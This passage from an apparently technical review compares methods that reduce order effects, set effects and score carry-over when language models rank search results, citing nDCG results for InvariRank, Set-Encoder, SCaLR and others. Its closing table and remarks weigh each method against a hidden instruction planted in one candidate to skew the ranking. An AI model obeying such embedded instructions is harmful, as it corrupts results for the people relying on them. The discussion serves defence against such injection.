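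By design, tau should be exactly 1. The small shortfall may come from rounding in the computation, but the paper doesn't explain it. When each change was tested separately for Llama on films, blocking attention between candidates gave a tau of 0.92, while sharing position numbers gave only 0.54. Most of the order effect in this model therefore came from attention between candidates.

InvariRank is close to judging each candidate alone, except that the model processes the shared instructions and history only once. The InvariRank paper acknowledges that, as with judging candidates alone, the model can't use one candidate to judge another. Losing that comparison may explain the drop of 0.02 to 0.05 in nDCG@10.

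These designs all require training. Yoon, Ahn and colleagues report in *RoToR* that changing the attention of an already trained model has had limited success on practical list tasks, partly because the altered position numbers differ from those used in training. Frohmann and colleagues also had poor results when they applied a training-free method to their grader. On one set of web searches, nDCG@10 fell by 0.122 and the rankings became less consistent.

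### Does interaction between candidates help?

Schlatt and colleagues compared Set-Encoder with an otherwise identical model that had no connection between passages. On web searches from 2019 and 2020, with two different retrievers, each model scored higher in two of the four comparisons. On the 2019 searches with passages retrieved by BM25, for example, Set-Encoder scored 0.727 and the other model 0.733. The connection made no clear difference on 13 other collections either. Schlatt and colleagues point out that human assessors had judged each passage by itself, so the test did not reward comparing them.

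They then changed the goal, so that a near-duplicate of a higher-ranked passage earned almost no credit.

| Model, trained to avoid near-duplicates | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Twin without connection | 0.785 | 0.753 |
| Set-Encoder | 0.779 | 0.743 |
| Set-Encoder, first trained to detect exact duplicates | 0.821 | 0.803 |

The connection helped only after the model had practised a task that required it. Even then, the lead over the twin was not statistically significant in either year.

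SCaLR averaged 56.8 with scores that use the whole list and 55.3 with scores that use one passage, but the list scores averaged only 52.1 without calibration towards the single-passage scores. The benefit of judging candidates together also depends on the task. Frohmann and colleagues found no measurable benefit from grading 20 passages together instead of one at a time when the goal was relevance. When the goal was to find two passages that jointly answer a question, grading ten together raised nDCG@10 by 0.043. Blocking all interaction therefore does little harm in ordinary search, but more when an answer depends on several candidates together.

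### Written scores and hidden instructions

Shuffling gives each item different predecessors, but it doesn't prevent carry-over from scores the model has already written. Frohmann and colleagues avoid written scores by adding an answer form to the prompt, with a grade of 0 already filled in for every passage. They then read the model's probabilities for the four possible grades at each place. Filling the form with 3s instead of 0s lowered nDCG@10 from 0.37 to 0.20, with the same passages in the same order. Grades in the text can therefore disturb later ones even when they contain no information about the passages.

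The table shows how each remedy affects the four kinds of influence. Carry-over means the influence of scores or ranks the model has already written, and the last column covers a hidden instruction in C that changes how the model compares A and B.

| Remedy | Order effects | Set effects | Carry-over | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over orders | reduced | remain | averaged | remains |
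| Repeated selection | reduced | remain, but vary by round | removed, since only the top choice counts | remains until C wins a round |
| Calibration for position | average bias reduced, rankings unstable | remain | removed, since only the top choice counts | remains |
| Random batches | averaged | averaged over the pool | averaged | diluted |
| DebiasFirst | reduced | not targeted | removed, since one step gives all scores | remains |
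| Penalty for disagreement | reduced | reduced | removed by the fixed form | not targeted |
| SCaLR | nearly removed | remain | removed | remains |
| Set-Encoder | removed | possible through the summary token | removed | possible through the summary token |
| InvariRank | nearly removed | removed | removed | removed |

None of these studies put a hidden instruction in a candidate, so the last column is an inference from how the methods work. Even InvariRank does not protect against an instruction that raises C's own score.
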